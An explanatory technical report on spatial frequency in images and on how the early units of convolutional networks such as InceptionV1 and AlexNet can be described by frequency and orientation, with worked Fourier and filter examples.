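# Spatial frequency as a way of describing features in convolutional vision networks

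## What spatial frequency means in an image and in a convolution

Spatial frequency is the number of cycles of a repeating light-dark pattern per unit of distance in an image. A distant picket fence in a photograph has a high spatial frequency because many pickets fit into each centimetre of the print. The same fence close up has a lower frequency, and a sky that brightens slowly toward the horizon has a frequency near zero. Vision scientists adopted the measure to describe cells in the visual cortex, many of which respond best to stripes of a particular width. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained neural network compute, also use it for convolutional networks, which are image classifiers that slide small grids of weights across the picture. Some parts of these networks respond to fine or coarse patterns regardless of the object, so a label such as "dog detector"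 doesn't describe them.

Using "frequency" precisely requires some signal processing, most of which is older than convolutional networks. This section begins with the simplest image that has a frequency.

### Gratings and their units

A grating is an image of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. *Transform domain* (2025), a chapter of a textbook in progress on image systems, writes it as

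$$I(x,y) = M\big(1 + A\sin(2\pi(f_x x + f_y y) + \phi)\big)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$, and $M$ is the mean brightness. The amplitude $A$ sets the contrast of the stripes and lies between 0 and 1, so that brightness never drops below zero. At $A = 0.1$ the stripes are faint, because brightness rises and falls by at most 10% of the mean. The phase $\phi$ sets where the peaks and troughs fall. Adding half a cycle to it swaps the light and dark stripes.

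$f_x$ and $f_y$ are the numbers of cycles per unit of distance along the two axes, and together they determine the grating's frequency and orientation. The frequency across the stripes is $f = \sqrt{f_x^2 + f_y^2}$, and brightness varies in the direction whose angle is $\mathrm{atan2}(f_y, f_x)$. When $f_y = 0$, brightness changes only from left to right, so the stripes are vertical. A grating with $f_x = 0.06$ and $f_y = 0.08$ cycles per pixel has a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel, and its brightness varies along a line at about 53 degrees to the horizontal. The wavelength, the length of one cycle, is the inverse of the frequency, which is 10 pixels here.

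"Per unit of distance" leaves the unit open, and three are in common use. Cycles per pixel suits calculations with small kernels. Cycles per image (cpi) counts how many cycles fit across the whole picture; course notes from the University of Auckland write the grating this way, with the term $2\pi ux/N$ inside the sine, where $N$ is the image width in pixels and $u$ the number of complete cycles. Conversion between the two is a division by the width:

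$$\text{cycles per pixel} = \frac{\text{cpi}}{N}, \qquad \text{wavelength in pixels} = \frac{N}{\text{cpi}}$$

Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually take images 224 pixels wide. At that size, 28 cycles per image (cpi) corresponds to a wavelength of 8 pixels, and 56 cpi, one octave (a doubling) higher, to a wavelength of 4. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) divided the whole frequency range of such images into seven octave-wide bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cpi. The central wavelengths run from 128 pixels down to 2. (Their methods section lists 128 cpi for the top band, but 112 continues the doubling.) They found that human object recognition was typically most sensitive to noise in the 28 to 56 cpi region.

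The finest pattern possible along a row alternates light and dark pixels, so its wavelength is 2 pixels. In a 224-pixel image, this limits the frequency along a row to 112 cpi. Diagonal patterns can exceed this limit. A one-pixel checkerboard has $f_x = f_y = 0.5$ cycles per pixel, which gives about 0.71 cycles per pixel across its diagonal stripes, or 158 cpi.

Cropping an image can change a texture's frequency in cycles per image (cpi) without changing its wavelength in pixels. Subramanian's team resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224 by 224. A texture with 64 cycles across the resized picture has a wavelength of 4 pixels before and after the crop, but its frequency falls from 64 cpi to 56. Resizing changes the wavelength instead. Shrinking a picture to half its width halves the wavelength in pixels and leaves the cpi the same, so a kernel of fixed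 size in pixels covers a larger share of the scene.

Vision scientists mostly use the third unit, cycles per degree of visual angle, which measures how fine the pattern is when it reaches the eye and so depends on the observer's distance. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a classic set of nature photographs that measured 256 by 256 pixels and spanned 15 degrees. That is about 17 pixels per degree, so a wavelength of 8 pixels is about 2.1 cycles per degree and a wavelength of 4 pixels is about 4.3. From half the distance, the same picture would span roughly twice the angle, and both figures would roughly halve. A network has no viewing distance because its input is an array of numbers. Giving its preferences in cycles per degree requires an assumption about how many degrees that array spans, and comparisons between networks and animals depend on that assumption.

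### The Fourier transform

Photographs are not gratings, but every digital image is a sum of gratings. The Fourier transform finds which ones. For an image $N_x$ pixels wide and $N_y$ pixels high, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{N_x-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N_y-1} I(x,y)\, e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{ux}{N_x} + \frac{vy}{N_y}\right)}$$

and the inverse, which *NFIG* (2025), a paper on generating images in order of frequency, sets out in full, rebuilds the image from the result:

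$$I(x,y) = \frac{1}{N_x N_y}\sum_{u=0}^{N_x-1}\sum_{v=0}^{N_y-1} F(u,v)\, e^{j2\pi\left(\frac{ux}{N_x} + \frac{vy}{N_y}\right)}$$

The integers $u$ and $v$ are frequencies in cycles per image, $u$ across the width and $v$ down the height, and $j$ is the square root of −1. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine wave, since $e^{j\theta} = \cos\theta + j\sin\theta$. The first formula multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by the cosine and sine waves with $u$ cycles across and $v$ cycles down, then adds up the products. If the image contains nothing at that frequency, the positive and negative products cancel and the sum is zero. Otherwise, the real part of $F(u,v)$ measures the match with the cosine, and the imaginary part measures the match with the sine, with its sign reversed. At $u = v = 0$ the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so $F(0,0)$ is the sum of all the pixel values.

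A single row of eight pixels is enough to see the arithmetic:

$$1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0$$

In one dimension, the transform is $F(k) = \sum_n I(n)\,e^{-j2\pi kn/8}$, where $n$ runs from 0 to 7. Only the four bright pixels, at $n = 0, 1, 4, 5$, contribute to the sum.

- For $k = 0$ every factor is 1, and the sum is 4. Dividing by eight pixels gives the mean brightness, 0.5.
- For $k = 2$ the factor makes a quarter turn at each pixel, running $1, -j, -1, j$ and then repeating. The bright pixels pick out $1 - j + 1 - j = 2 - 2j$.
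- For $k = 4$ the factor alternates between 1 and −1, and the bright pixels give $1 - 1 + 1 - 1 = 0$.
- For odd $k$ the factors at $n = 0$ and $n = 4$ are opposite, as are those at $n = 1$ and $n = 5$, so everything cancels.
- For $k = 6$ the sum is $2 + 2j$, the mirror image of $k = 2$.

The mirror term carries no new information. Pixel values are real numbers, and for real inputs the upper half of the spectrum always repeats the lower half with the sign of the imaginary part reversed. Putting the three non-zero terms into the inverse formula gives

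$$I(n) = 0.5 + 0.707\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi n}{2} - \tfrac{\pi}{4}\right)$$

which does return 1, 1, 0, 0 and then repeats. The row is a constant plus one wave with two cycles per row. Its amplitude, 0.707, is $2|F(2)|/8$; the factor 2 is there because the wave's content sits half at $k = 2$ and half at the mirror frequency. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, print the rule without that factor, and a reader who follows them on a real-valued row will get half the true amplitude. Their notes also include Parseval's theorem, by which the energy of a signal is the same in both descriptions. With the scaling used here, the squared pixels add up to 4, and so do the squared magnitudes of $F$ after division by eight: $(16 + 8 + 8)/8 = 4$. Half the energy belongs to the mean and half to the stripes.

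Each $F(u,v)$ is a complex number with a magnitude and an angle. The magnitudes across all frequencies form the amplitude spectrum, and their squares form the power or energy spectrum. The angles form the phase spectrum. Moving the row above one pixel to the left, to 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, changes $F(2)$ from $2 - 2j$ to $2 + 2j$. The magnitude remains 2.83, while the angle changes from −45 to +45 degrees. This is why Oliva and Torralba (2001), in *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, describe the amplitude spectrum as unlocalised. It contains information about the orientation, smoothness, length and width of the contours in a scene, while the phase spectrum contains information about the form and position of the scene's parts. Saying that an image "has a lot of high frequency" therefore describes only its amplitude spectrum and doesn't specify where the fine detail is.

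Frequency is also different from sharpness of outline, though the two are easy to confuse. If the stripes are widened to 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the magnitude is 2.61 at one cycle per row and 1.08 at three. The pattern has only one cycle per row, but its abrupt edges need a second, faster wave to steepen the first. A single edge between two large smooth regions has content at many frequencies, so a unit that responds to it could be an edge detector or a detector of some frequency band, and we can't tell which from the spectrum of that one stimulus.

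### Filtering, and what photographs contain

A filter changes the amplitudes of some frequencies and leaves others nearly unchanged. A low-pass filter weakens frequencies above a cut-off, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter weakens frequencies below a cut-off, which removes slow shading but keeps outlines and texture. A band-pass filter keeps only a range in between. Fleet and Jepson build all three by blurring. Their low-pass filter blurs a photograph along rows and columns with the five weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 (divided by 16). Subtracting the blurred picture from the original gives a high-pass filter, and subtracting a heavy blur from a light one gives a band-pass filter. Networks can learn similar combinations because these require only positive and negative weights.

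What comes out of a filter depends on what went in, and photographs have a lopsided spectrum. Averaged over many scenes, Oliva and Torralba report, energy falls with frequency roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ near 2. Amplitude, the square root of energy, then falls as $1/f$, so doubling the frequency halves the amplitude. Published exponents scatter around this value:

- *The Shape of Events* (2026) measured 2.46 for the energy of ImageNet photographs, which is 1.23 for amplitude. The fit covered frequencies from 2% to 25% of the maximum.
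- *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives amplitude exponents for natural scenes of 0.8 to 1.5, with a peak at 1.2.
- *Transform domain* has a lower range for amplitude, 0.5 to 1.

The first figure is the relevant one for a network trained on ImageNet, and the second agrees with it. But the exponent varies widely between scenes. Oliva and Torralba found energy exponents near 1 for scenes full of textured, detailed objects and near 3 for scenes with large objects and smooth edges. They could trust their fits only below 0.35 cycles per pixel, because noise and sampling errors corrupt the finest detail. Grey levels have little effect on the exponent. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* describes how Ruderman converted every picture in his collection to pure black and white, and the fitted parameter of the exponent moved only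 from 0.19 to 0.20.

Fine bands still hold a substantial share of an image's energy despite this decline. In two dimensions, each octave contains about four times as many distinct gratings as the octave below it, because the ring of frequencies has twice the width and twice the circumference. If energy per grating falls as $1/f^2$, it drops to a quarter over the same step, so every octave holds the same total energy. The steeper ImageNet exponent shifts the balance slightly toward coarse patterns. Still, any one fine grating is weak in a typical photograph, so a unit's average response to photographs reflects both its own preference and the statistics of the photographs. Measuring the preference alone requires controlling the amplitude of the stimulus.

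### The sampling limit

The limit of half a cycle per pixel is an instance of a general rule that a pattern needs at least two samples per cycle (University of Washington lecture slides, *Image Sampling*). When the samples are too sparse, faster patterns appear as slower ones, an error called aliasing. On an eight-pixel row, a wave of six cycles takes exactly the same values at the pixels as a wave of two, since $\cos(2\pi \cdot 6n/8) = \cos(2\pi \cdot 2n/8)$ for every whole number $n$. No later computation can distinguish the two. Aliasing also causes the moiré patterns in photographs of striped shirts.

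Aliasing also arises when software discards pixels. Keeping every second pixel of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 leaves 1, 1, 1, 1, which turns the finest stripes into a uniform surface. Many convolutional networks skip pixels this way. The remedy given in the University of Toronto slides on sampling is to apply a low-pass filter first, which removes frequencies too high for the new grid to represent.

### Convolutional networks

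A convolutional network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of maps into another. The input is three maps, which hold the red, green and blue values of the pixels. A kernel is a small grid of weights learned in training. The network slides the kernel across the image and, at each position, multiplies the same weights by the values beneath them, sums the products over all the input maps and adds a constant. The results form one new map, called a channel. In this report, "unit" means one channel of a layer, applied at every position, and "neuron" means a biological cell.

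The sum then passes through a non-linear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer applies its kernels to the resulting maps. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that its response depends on. In the first layer, this is the area under the kernel. Receptive fields grow in higher layers. After two layers of kernels three pixels wide, a unit's response depends on five pixels of the original row. The stride is the distance the kernel moves at each step. A layer with a stride of 2 computes its response only at every second position, which halves the width of the map and makes receptive fields grow faster in later layers. If the first of the two layers has a stride of 2, the receptive field after the second layer is seven pixels wide instead of five.

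The sliding sum is what connects networks to frequency. In one dimension, with kernel $h$ and input $I$, its output is the convolution

$$r(n) = \sum_m h(m)\, I(n-m)$$

Network software usually applies the kernel in the opposite direction, with $n+m$ in place of $n-m$. For real weights, this changes phases but not amplitudes, so the kernel passes the same frequencies.

Suppose the input is a pure wave $e^{j\omega n}$, where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per pixel: $2\pi$ times the cycles per pixel, so that the sampling limit is $\omega = \pi$. Substituting it in, as Fleet and Jepson do, gives

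$$r(n) = \sum_m h(m)\,e^{j\omega(n-m)} = e^{j\omega n}\sum_m h(m)\,e^{-j\omega m} = H(\omega)\,e^{j\omega n}$$

The output is the same wave times a single complex number $H(\omega)$, which is the Fourier transform of the kernel. Its magnitude is the gain, the factor by which the kernel multiplies the wave's amplitude, and its angle is a shift in phase. No other frequency appears. And because any image is a sum of waves, the same holds for all of them together. That is the convolution theorem: the Fourier transform of a convolution is the product of the two Fourier transforms. (In the discrete version the row wraps round, so that its last pixel neighbours its first. Real networks usually pad the borders instead, which breaks the rule near the edges of the picture.)

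Two kernels of two weights each show what this buys. The kernel $[1, 1]$ adds neighbouring pixels. Its transform is $H(\omega) = 1 + e^{-j\omega}$, and the squared gain, following the derivation by Smith (2007), in *Amplitude Response*, is

$$(1+\cos\omega)^2 + \sin^2\omega = 2 + 2\cos\omega = 4\cos^2(\omega/2)$$

so the gain is $2|\cos(\omega/2)|$. The kernel $[1, -1]$ subtracts neighbouring pixels. Serafin, in *Introduction to digital filters*, presents it (halved) as the simplest high-pass filter and leaves its response as an exercise. The solution differs by one sign: $(1-\cos\omega)^2 + \sin^2\omega = 2 - 2\cos\omega = 4\sin^2(\omega/2)$, which makes the gain $2|\sin(\omega/2)|$.

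| Wavelength (pixels) | cpi in a 224-pixel image | Gain of [1, 1] | Gain of [1, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform surface | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 14 | 1.96 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.85 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 56 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 112 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The sum passes coarse patterns and removes the finest one, while the difference does the reverse. On the eight-pixel row from earlier, with a wavelength of 4, $[1,1]$ gives 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and $[1,-1]$ gives 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. Both kernels multiply the wave's amplitude by 1.41, from 0.707 to 1, but the first doubles the mean and the second removes it.

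Applying one kernel after the other multiplies their gains. The combined kernel, $[1, 0, -1]$, is a band-pass filter. Its gain is $4|\sin(\omega/2)\cos(\omega/2)| = 2|\sin\omega|$, which is zero for uniform surfaces and the finest stripes, and largest at a wavelength of 4 pixels.

All of this holds only up to the ReLU. Setting the negative values of 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 to zero leaves 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The transform of that row is 2 at zero, two, four and six cycles. The mean is nonzero again, and the row has a component at four cycles that neither the input nor the convolution's output contained. This matters little for a first-layer unit, because its kernel still determines exactly how strongly each grating drives the ReLU. A unit several layers up has no single kernel to transform, so researchers have to measure its frequency preference with test images.

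Stride can also make a unit's response depend on the position of the stripes. When the filter $[1,-1]$ is applied to the finest stripes (1, 0, 1, 0 and so on), the output alternates between 1 and −1. A stride of 2 keeps only the 1s, so a uniform map represents a fine texture. If the image shifts by one pixel, only the −1s remain, and the ReLU turns them into zeros. A fair test of a unit's frequency preference therefore has to try each grating at several phases.

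### Locating a pattern in space and in frequency

The kernel $[1, 0, -1]$ is very local, covering only three pixels, but it responds to a wide range of frequencies. Its gain is above half its maximum for wavelengths between 2.4 and 12 pixels, a range of 2.3 octaves. Lengthening the kernel to $[1, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0, -1]$ keeps the peak gain at a wavelength of 4 pixels and narrows the range to about 0.9 octaves. However, the response then depends on seven pixels and no longer distinguishes a pattern at one end of them from a pattern at the other.

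Every choice of weights trades precision in position against precision in frequency. At the extremes, a single bright pixel has an exact position and a flat amplitude spectrum, while an endless sine wave has one frequency and no position. *Transform domain* illustrates the first case by adding waves together to build a thin line in the middle of an image 129 columns wide. The sum of the first four waves is a broad smear. With 64 waves, they cancel one another everywhere except at the centre, and the line is sharp. Adding more brings back some ripples beside the line, which disappear again once all 128 waves are included.

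A window of $L$ pixels can measure frequency only to within roughly $1/L$ cycles per pixel. For a seven-pixel window on a 224-pixel image, that is 32 cycles per image (cpi), more than the gap between 28 and 56 cpi, so a first-layer kernel of that size can respond more strongly to one of these frequencies but cannot fully isolate it. To find roughly where in a scene each frequency occurred, Oliva and Torralba took separate Fourier transforms in overlapping windows 64 pixels across, at 8 by 8 positions in images of 256 by 256 pixels. This measured frequency to within about 4 cpi, but located it only to within a 64-pixel window.

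The exact form of the limit uses standard deviations. If $\sigma_x$ is the spread of a filter's energy in space and $\sigma_f$ its spread in frequency, then

$$\sigma_x\,\sigma_f \ge \frac{1}{4\pi}$$

A bell-shaped (Gaussian) window minimizes the product of the spreads in position and spatial frequency. A sinusoid multiplied by such a window is a Gabor filter, and many first-layer kernels of trained networks resemble one.

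## First-layer and second-layer units described by frequency and orientation

The Gabor filter was a model of cells in the visual cortex before anyone found it in trained networks, and much of the vocabulary for describing early units comes from its use in neuroscience.

In the 1960s Fergus Campbell and John Robson measured the lowest contrast at which people could see the stripes in a grating. According to *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions*, sensitivity peaked near 3 cycles per degree, over a range of 0.1 to 100. Campbell and Robson then proposed that the visual system contains separate channels, each tuned to its own band of frequencies. *The Biophysics of Visual Edge Detection* contrasts this with the slightly older account of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, in which cortical cells detect bars and edges of particular widths and orientations. The review lists the channels' wide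 bandwidth, 1.6 octaves, as a weakness of Campbell and Robson's model, because a true Fourier analyser would need much narrower bands.

Physiologists, including Russell De Valois, found cells tuned to spatial frequency. *An adaptive scale Gaussian filter to explain White's illusion* places them in the primary visual cortex of cats and macaques. Recent work also still supports the evidence for spatial frequency channels in people. *Spatial frequency channels depend on stimulus bandwidth in normal and amblyopic vision* (2023) reports very consistent channels across several datasets, although in normal vision their tuning shifted to lower frequencies when the test pattern was noise instead of a grating.

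The same cell can be both a bar detector and a frequency channel, because a cell that prefers a bright bar with dark flanks also prefers stripes of about that width. Hubel and Wiesel described simple cells as detectors of bars and edges, and John Daugman's two-dimensional Gabor model of these cells covers both descriptions with one formula. More recently, *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) describes a simple cell as approximately a linear filter, usually Gabor-like, followed by a threshold such as a ReLU, which is also how a first-layer unit is built.

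### The Gabor filter and its transform

In two dimensions, the formula for a Gabor filter is

$$g(x,y) = K\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2s^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2t^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f_0x'+\phi)$$

with coordinates centred on the filter and turned to line up with its stripes:

$$x' = (x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y' = -(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

- $x_0, y_0$ is the centre of the window. A network slides its kernels over the whole image, so for a unit this is only a position within the kernel.
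- $\theta$ is the direction in which brightness varies. At $\theta = 0$ the stripes are vertical.
- $f_0$ is the frequency of the wave in cycles per pixel.
- $\phi$ is the phase. At 0 the filter has a bright bar in the middle with dark flanks. At 90 degrees it is bright on one side of the centre and dark on the other, which makes it an edge detector.
- $s$ and $t$ are the standard deviations of the window across and along the stripes.
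- $K$ scales the whole filter.

The Fourier transform takes three steps. For a centred filter with $\theta = 0$, the cosine is half the sum of $e^{j(2\pi f_0x+\phi)}$ and $e^{-j(2\pi f_0x+\phi)}$. The transform of the bell-shaped window is another bell, centred on zero frequency, which I'll write as $E(a,b)=\exp(-2\pi^2(s^2a^2+t^2b^2))$ up to a constant. And multiplying any function by $e^{j2\pi f_0x}$ slides its transform along by $f_0$. Putting these together gives

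$$G(f_x,f_y)=\pi Kst\left[e^{j\phi}E(f_x-f_0,\,f_y)+e^{-j\phi}E(f_x+f_0,\,f_y)\right]$$

The filter's amplitude spectrum is a pair of blobs at $(f_0,0)$ and $(-f_0,0)$, which are mirror images, as for any real kernel. Turning the filter by $\theta$ turns the blobs by the same angle. The filter passes a grating only if the grating's frequency and direction put it inside a blob, so it selects for frequency and orientation together. Each blob has standard deviations of $1/(2\pi s)$ and $1/(2\pi t)$, so widening the window across the stripes narrows the band of frequencies, and lengthening it along the stripes narrows the range of orientations.

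A round window with $s = t = 1.5$ pixels just about fits in a kernel seven pixels wide. If the filter has a wavelength of 4 pixels, its gain stays above half its maximum for gratings with wavelengths from 8 pixels down to 2.7, or from 28 to 84 cycles per image in a 224-pixel picture. This range is 1.6 octaves, the same width that counted against the cortical channels. The filter is also broadly tuned for orientation, since a grating of the preferred frequency still gets half the maximum gain when it is rotated 29 degrees from the preferred orientation.

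The phase $\phi$ appears only in the two complex factors. It barely affects the magnitude except near zero frequency, where the tails of the blobs overlap. In this example, the tails add for $\phi = 0$, so the bar detector passes uniform brightness at about an eighth of its peak gain. At $\phi = 90$ degrees the tails cancel, so the edge detector does not respond to a uniform surface.

### What the first layer learns

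InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, is the best-documented case. In the Circuits project, OpenAI researchers studied the network unit by unit and catalogued the early layers by hand, sorting the units into families. The first layer, conv2d0, has 64 units. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) gives a count of 28 Gabor filters in this layer, taken from the catalogue. Each filter is 7 by 7 pixels and is applied with a stride of 2. Most of the other units are colour-contrast units, which respond to one colour next to a roughly opposite one, such as orange beside blue. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalogue, the two families make up 85% of the layer, leaving about nine or ten units in neither.

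The Gabor filters in InceptionV1 are messier than those in later networks. The Circuits researchers suspected that the training signal barely reached the first layers, because the network predates techniques such as batch normalisation that make deep models easier to train.

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper cite earlier work arguing that different networks form similar early filters, mostly Gabors and colour blobs. Their collection holds over 1.4 billion filters from 647 trained networks, covering 11 tasks and 71 datasets, and they found the filters fairly similar across most groups. The collection supports the Gabor claim less strongly than its size suggests, because it includes only 3 by 3 kernels. A kernel three pixels wide holds less than one cycle at a wavelength of 4 pixels, so it can't show the repeating stripes by which people recognise a Gabor. Gavrikov and Keuper also found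 that classification models differ in their first layers as well as their deep ones, contrary to the usual view that early layers are interchangeable.

In the first layer, filters that are more selective for colour tend to prefer lower spatial frequencies. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, measured both properties in 16 trained copies of a modified AlexNet. The colour index is near 0 when a filter's red, green and blue weights follow the same pattern and near 1 when two of them are opposed. Preferred frequency is given in cycles per filter, the number of cycles across the kernel. One typical filter preferred red, with a colour index of 0.994 and a preferred frequency of zero. Another strongly preferred oblique stripes, with a colour index of 0.001 and a preferred frequency of 2 cycles per filter. Across the filters of one copy, the rank correlation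 with preferred frequency was −0.66 for colour index and 0.68 for orientation selectivity. The same relationships appeared in all 16 copies, though a minority of filters were selective for both colour and orientation.

The labels "low-frequency" and "colour" often apply to the same first-layer units, which makes it harder to tell which property organises later layers.

### From simple Gabors to complex Gabors

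Gabor filters in a trained first layer almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. Flipping the sign is the same as adding 180 degrees to the phase $\phi$, so the two filters have identical amplitude spectra and therefore the same frequency band and orientation.

The ReLU explains why a network would need both. If the convolution at some position gives $r$, one unit outputs $\max(0,r)$ and its partner outputs $\max(0,-r)$. Either unit alone loses half the information, but subtracting the second output from the first recovers $r$. Adding the outputs gives $|r|$, the strength of the match regardless of which stripes are dark.

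The second layer, conv2d1, can do that addition. It is a 1 by 1 convolution, so each of its units has a single weight for each first-layer unit and no spatial pattern. The Circuits researchers found a family of units whose large positive weights go to several Gabors of similar orientation, including opposite-sign partners. They called these units complex Gabors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex. Cadena notes that complex cells, like simple cells, are selective for an orientation and a frequency. *Neuroscientific Basis for Convolutional Networks*, a set of study notes on the textbook *Deep Learning*, adds that complex cells combine simple cells with the same orientation and frequency but different phases.

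Sliding a grating of the preferred frequency under the filters shows how much phase tolerance this provides. A Gabor's match with the grating is $\cos\psi$ times its maximum, where $\psi$ is how far the grating has moved, in degrees of a cycle. The table lists the response after the ReLU for one Gabor, for its negative, for the sum of the two, and for the sum of two such pairs a quarter of a cycle apart.

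| Shift of the grating | Gabor | Its negative | One pair | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 135° | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The single Gabor gives no response at half of all positions. One opposite-sign pair responds equally to light-dark and dark-light stripes but drops to zero at a quarter-cycle shift. With two pairs, the response never falls below 1 but rises as much as 41% above that. Squaring the responses of a quarter-cycle pair before adding them would remove this variation, because $\cos^2\psi+\sin^2\psi=1$. All of these combinations keep the single Gabor's frequency and orientation preferences, because every filter in the sum has its blobs in the same place in the frequency plane.

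In InceptionV1 some of the tolerance comes from a max-pooling step between the two layers, which keeps the largest response in each 3 by 3 patch of a map. Neighbouring positions on the conv2d0 maps are two pixels apart because of the stride. For stripes with a wavelength of 4 pixels that is half a cycle, so pooling a single Gabor already produces the "one pair" column. Pooling a single Gabor does not cover both polarities of an isolated edge, because moving a light-to-dark edge never turns it into a dark-to-light one. The opposite-sign filter covers the other polarity.

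### Families named by frequency

The 28 Gabor units in conv2d0 differ in frequency, but the Circuits catalogue has no family named for frequency in that layer. Names based on frequency first appear in conv2d1, whose families Dey and colleagues list as low frequency, Gabor, colour contrast, complex Gabor, multicolour, colour, hatch, and uncategorised. Low-frequency units respond to coarser edges than the Gabor units do. Hatch units respond to fine stripes in two crossing directions, so they have a preferred frequency but no single preferred orientation.

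In conv2d2, which has 192 units and 3 by 3 kernels, frequency mostly describes textures. The catalogue includes low-frequency, high-frequency, hatch and Gabor-like textures. Lines are a larger group, at about a quarter of the layer. A few units respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field. The next layer, mixed3a, contains the fifteen units that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* is named after.

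"Low frequency" is relative in these layers. With the pooling step included, a conv2d1 unit depends on a region 11 pixels wide and a conv2d2 unit on one 19 pixels wide. One full cycle across those widths corresponds to about 20 and 12 cycles per image, respectively, which is still fairly fine for a photograph. Across the same widths, a much lower frequency looks like a steady gradient in brightness.

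People made the catalogue by looking at units one at a time. Dey's team tested whether frequency also shows up when all the units in a layer are taken together. They recorded a layer's responses at one random position in each of a million ImageNet photographs, then used standard statistical methods to find a few directions that explain how the responses vary together. For points along each direction, they generated an image that would reproduce the responses, and looked at how the images changed along it.

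The methods were first tested on an artificial layer of 28 Gabors that differed only in frequency, angle and phase, so the properties to be recovered were known. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, missed angle, and two other methods recovered none of them. In the real first layer, conv2d0, ICA with 16 components found frequency, as a direction along which vertical edges became steadily finer, as well as Gabor angle, Gabor phase and four colour contrasts. PCA missed frequency in conv2d0 but found it in the second layer, conv2d1, where ICA again found all three properties. Phase still appeared in conv2d1, which makes sense because that layer contains ordinary Gabors as well as complex ones.

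This check is at best partly independent, because the researchers took the list of properties to look for from the Circuits catalogue and judged the images by eye. They also warn of confirmation bias. Their result shows that finding a frequency axis doesn't depend on the choice of individual units, but no such axis appears among the 16 PCA directions in conv2d0, which suggests that frequency accounts for less of the variance than orientation or colour.

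Sorting by unit can also hide features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers. This method rewrites a layer's responses as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Unit 44 of conv2d1, which the catalogue had been unable to classify, split into features for brightness gradients in several orientations, for colour contrast, and for complex Gabor patterns. One of the gradient features was fairly clean across its whole range of activation. Gorton presents these as examples from an early study, not a survey, so it is still unknown how many frequency-tuned features the unit-by-unit families miss.

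### Frequency in the pattern of weights

If spatial frequency is part of how a network is organized, and not only a way for people to describe it, it should affect which units connect to which. The oldest hint that it does comes from AlexNet. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches so that they could train it on two graphics processors, and the branches had no connections between them until after the second layer. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed on one branch and low-frequency colour detectors on the other, although the design did not specify this division.

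Voss, Olah and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the split recurs when they retrain AlexNet, when they divide the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they train on Places, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They suggest a feedback loop in which the second half of a branch tends to learn features that it can build from those in the first half, and the first half learns features that the second half can use.

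They also wanted to know whether the same division exists in layers without branches. InceptionV1 has branches in its later layers but not in its first two, so they took the weights between those two and replaced each weight with its absolute value, so that only the strength of a connection counted and not whether it excites or inhibits. Then they applied a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of importance:

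$$|W| = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $u_k$ assigns a coordinate to every first-layer unit, each $v_k$ assigns one to every second-layer unit, and $\sigma_k$ measures how much the pattern contributes. First-layer units with similar coordinates tend to connect to the same second-layer units.

The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next strongest appeared to be frequency. The same two patterns showed up in a copy trained on Places365. Voss's team labelled them "color?" and "frequency?", with question marks, based on where the units landed in the plot. I think the frequency label is the less certain of the two. Colour units tend to be coarse, so the colour pattern already absorbs part of any difference in frequency, and the team did not test the label by correlating the units' measured frequencies with their coordinates.

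The decomposition did, however, lead to the prediction that a network with more than two branches would start to divide by frequency as well as colour. Voss's team built a small ImageNet model with four branches in its first layer, which came out as high-frequency black-and-white, mid-frequency and mostly black-and-white, mid-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour. This fits the prediction, but it is only one model, and its branches were sorted by eye. The branches also don't cover every combination of colour and frequency, because none is high-frequency colour or low-frequency black-and-white. They could almost be placed on a single scale from high-frequency black-and-white to low-frequency colour.

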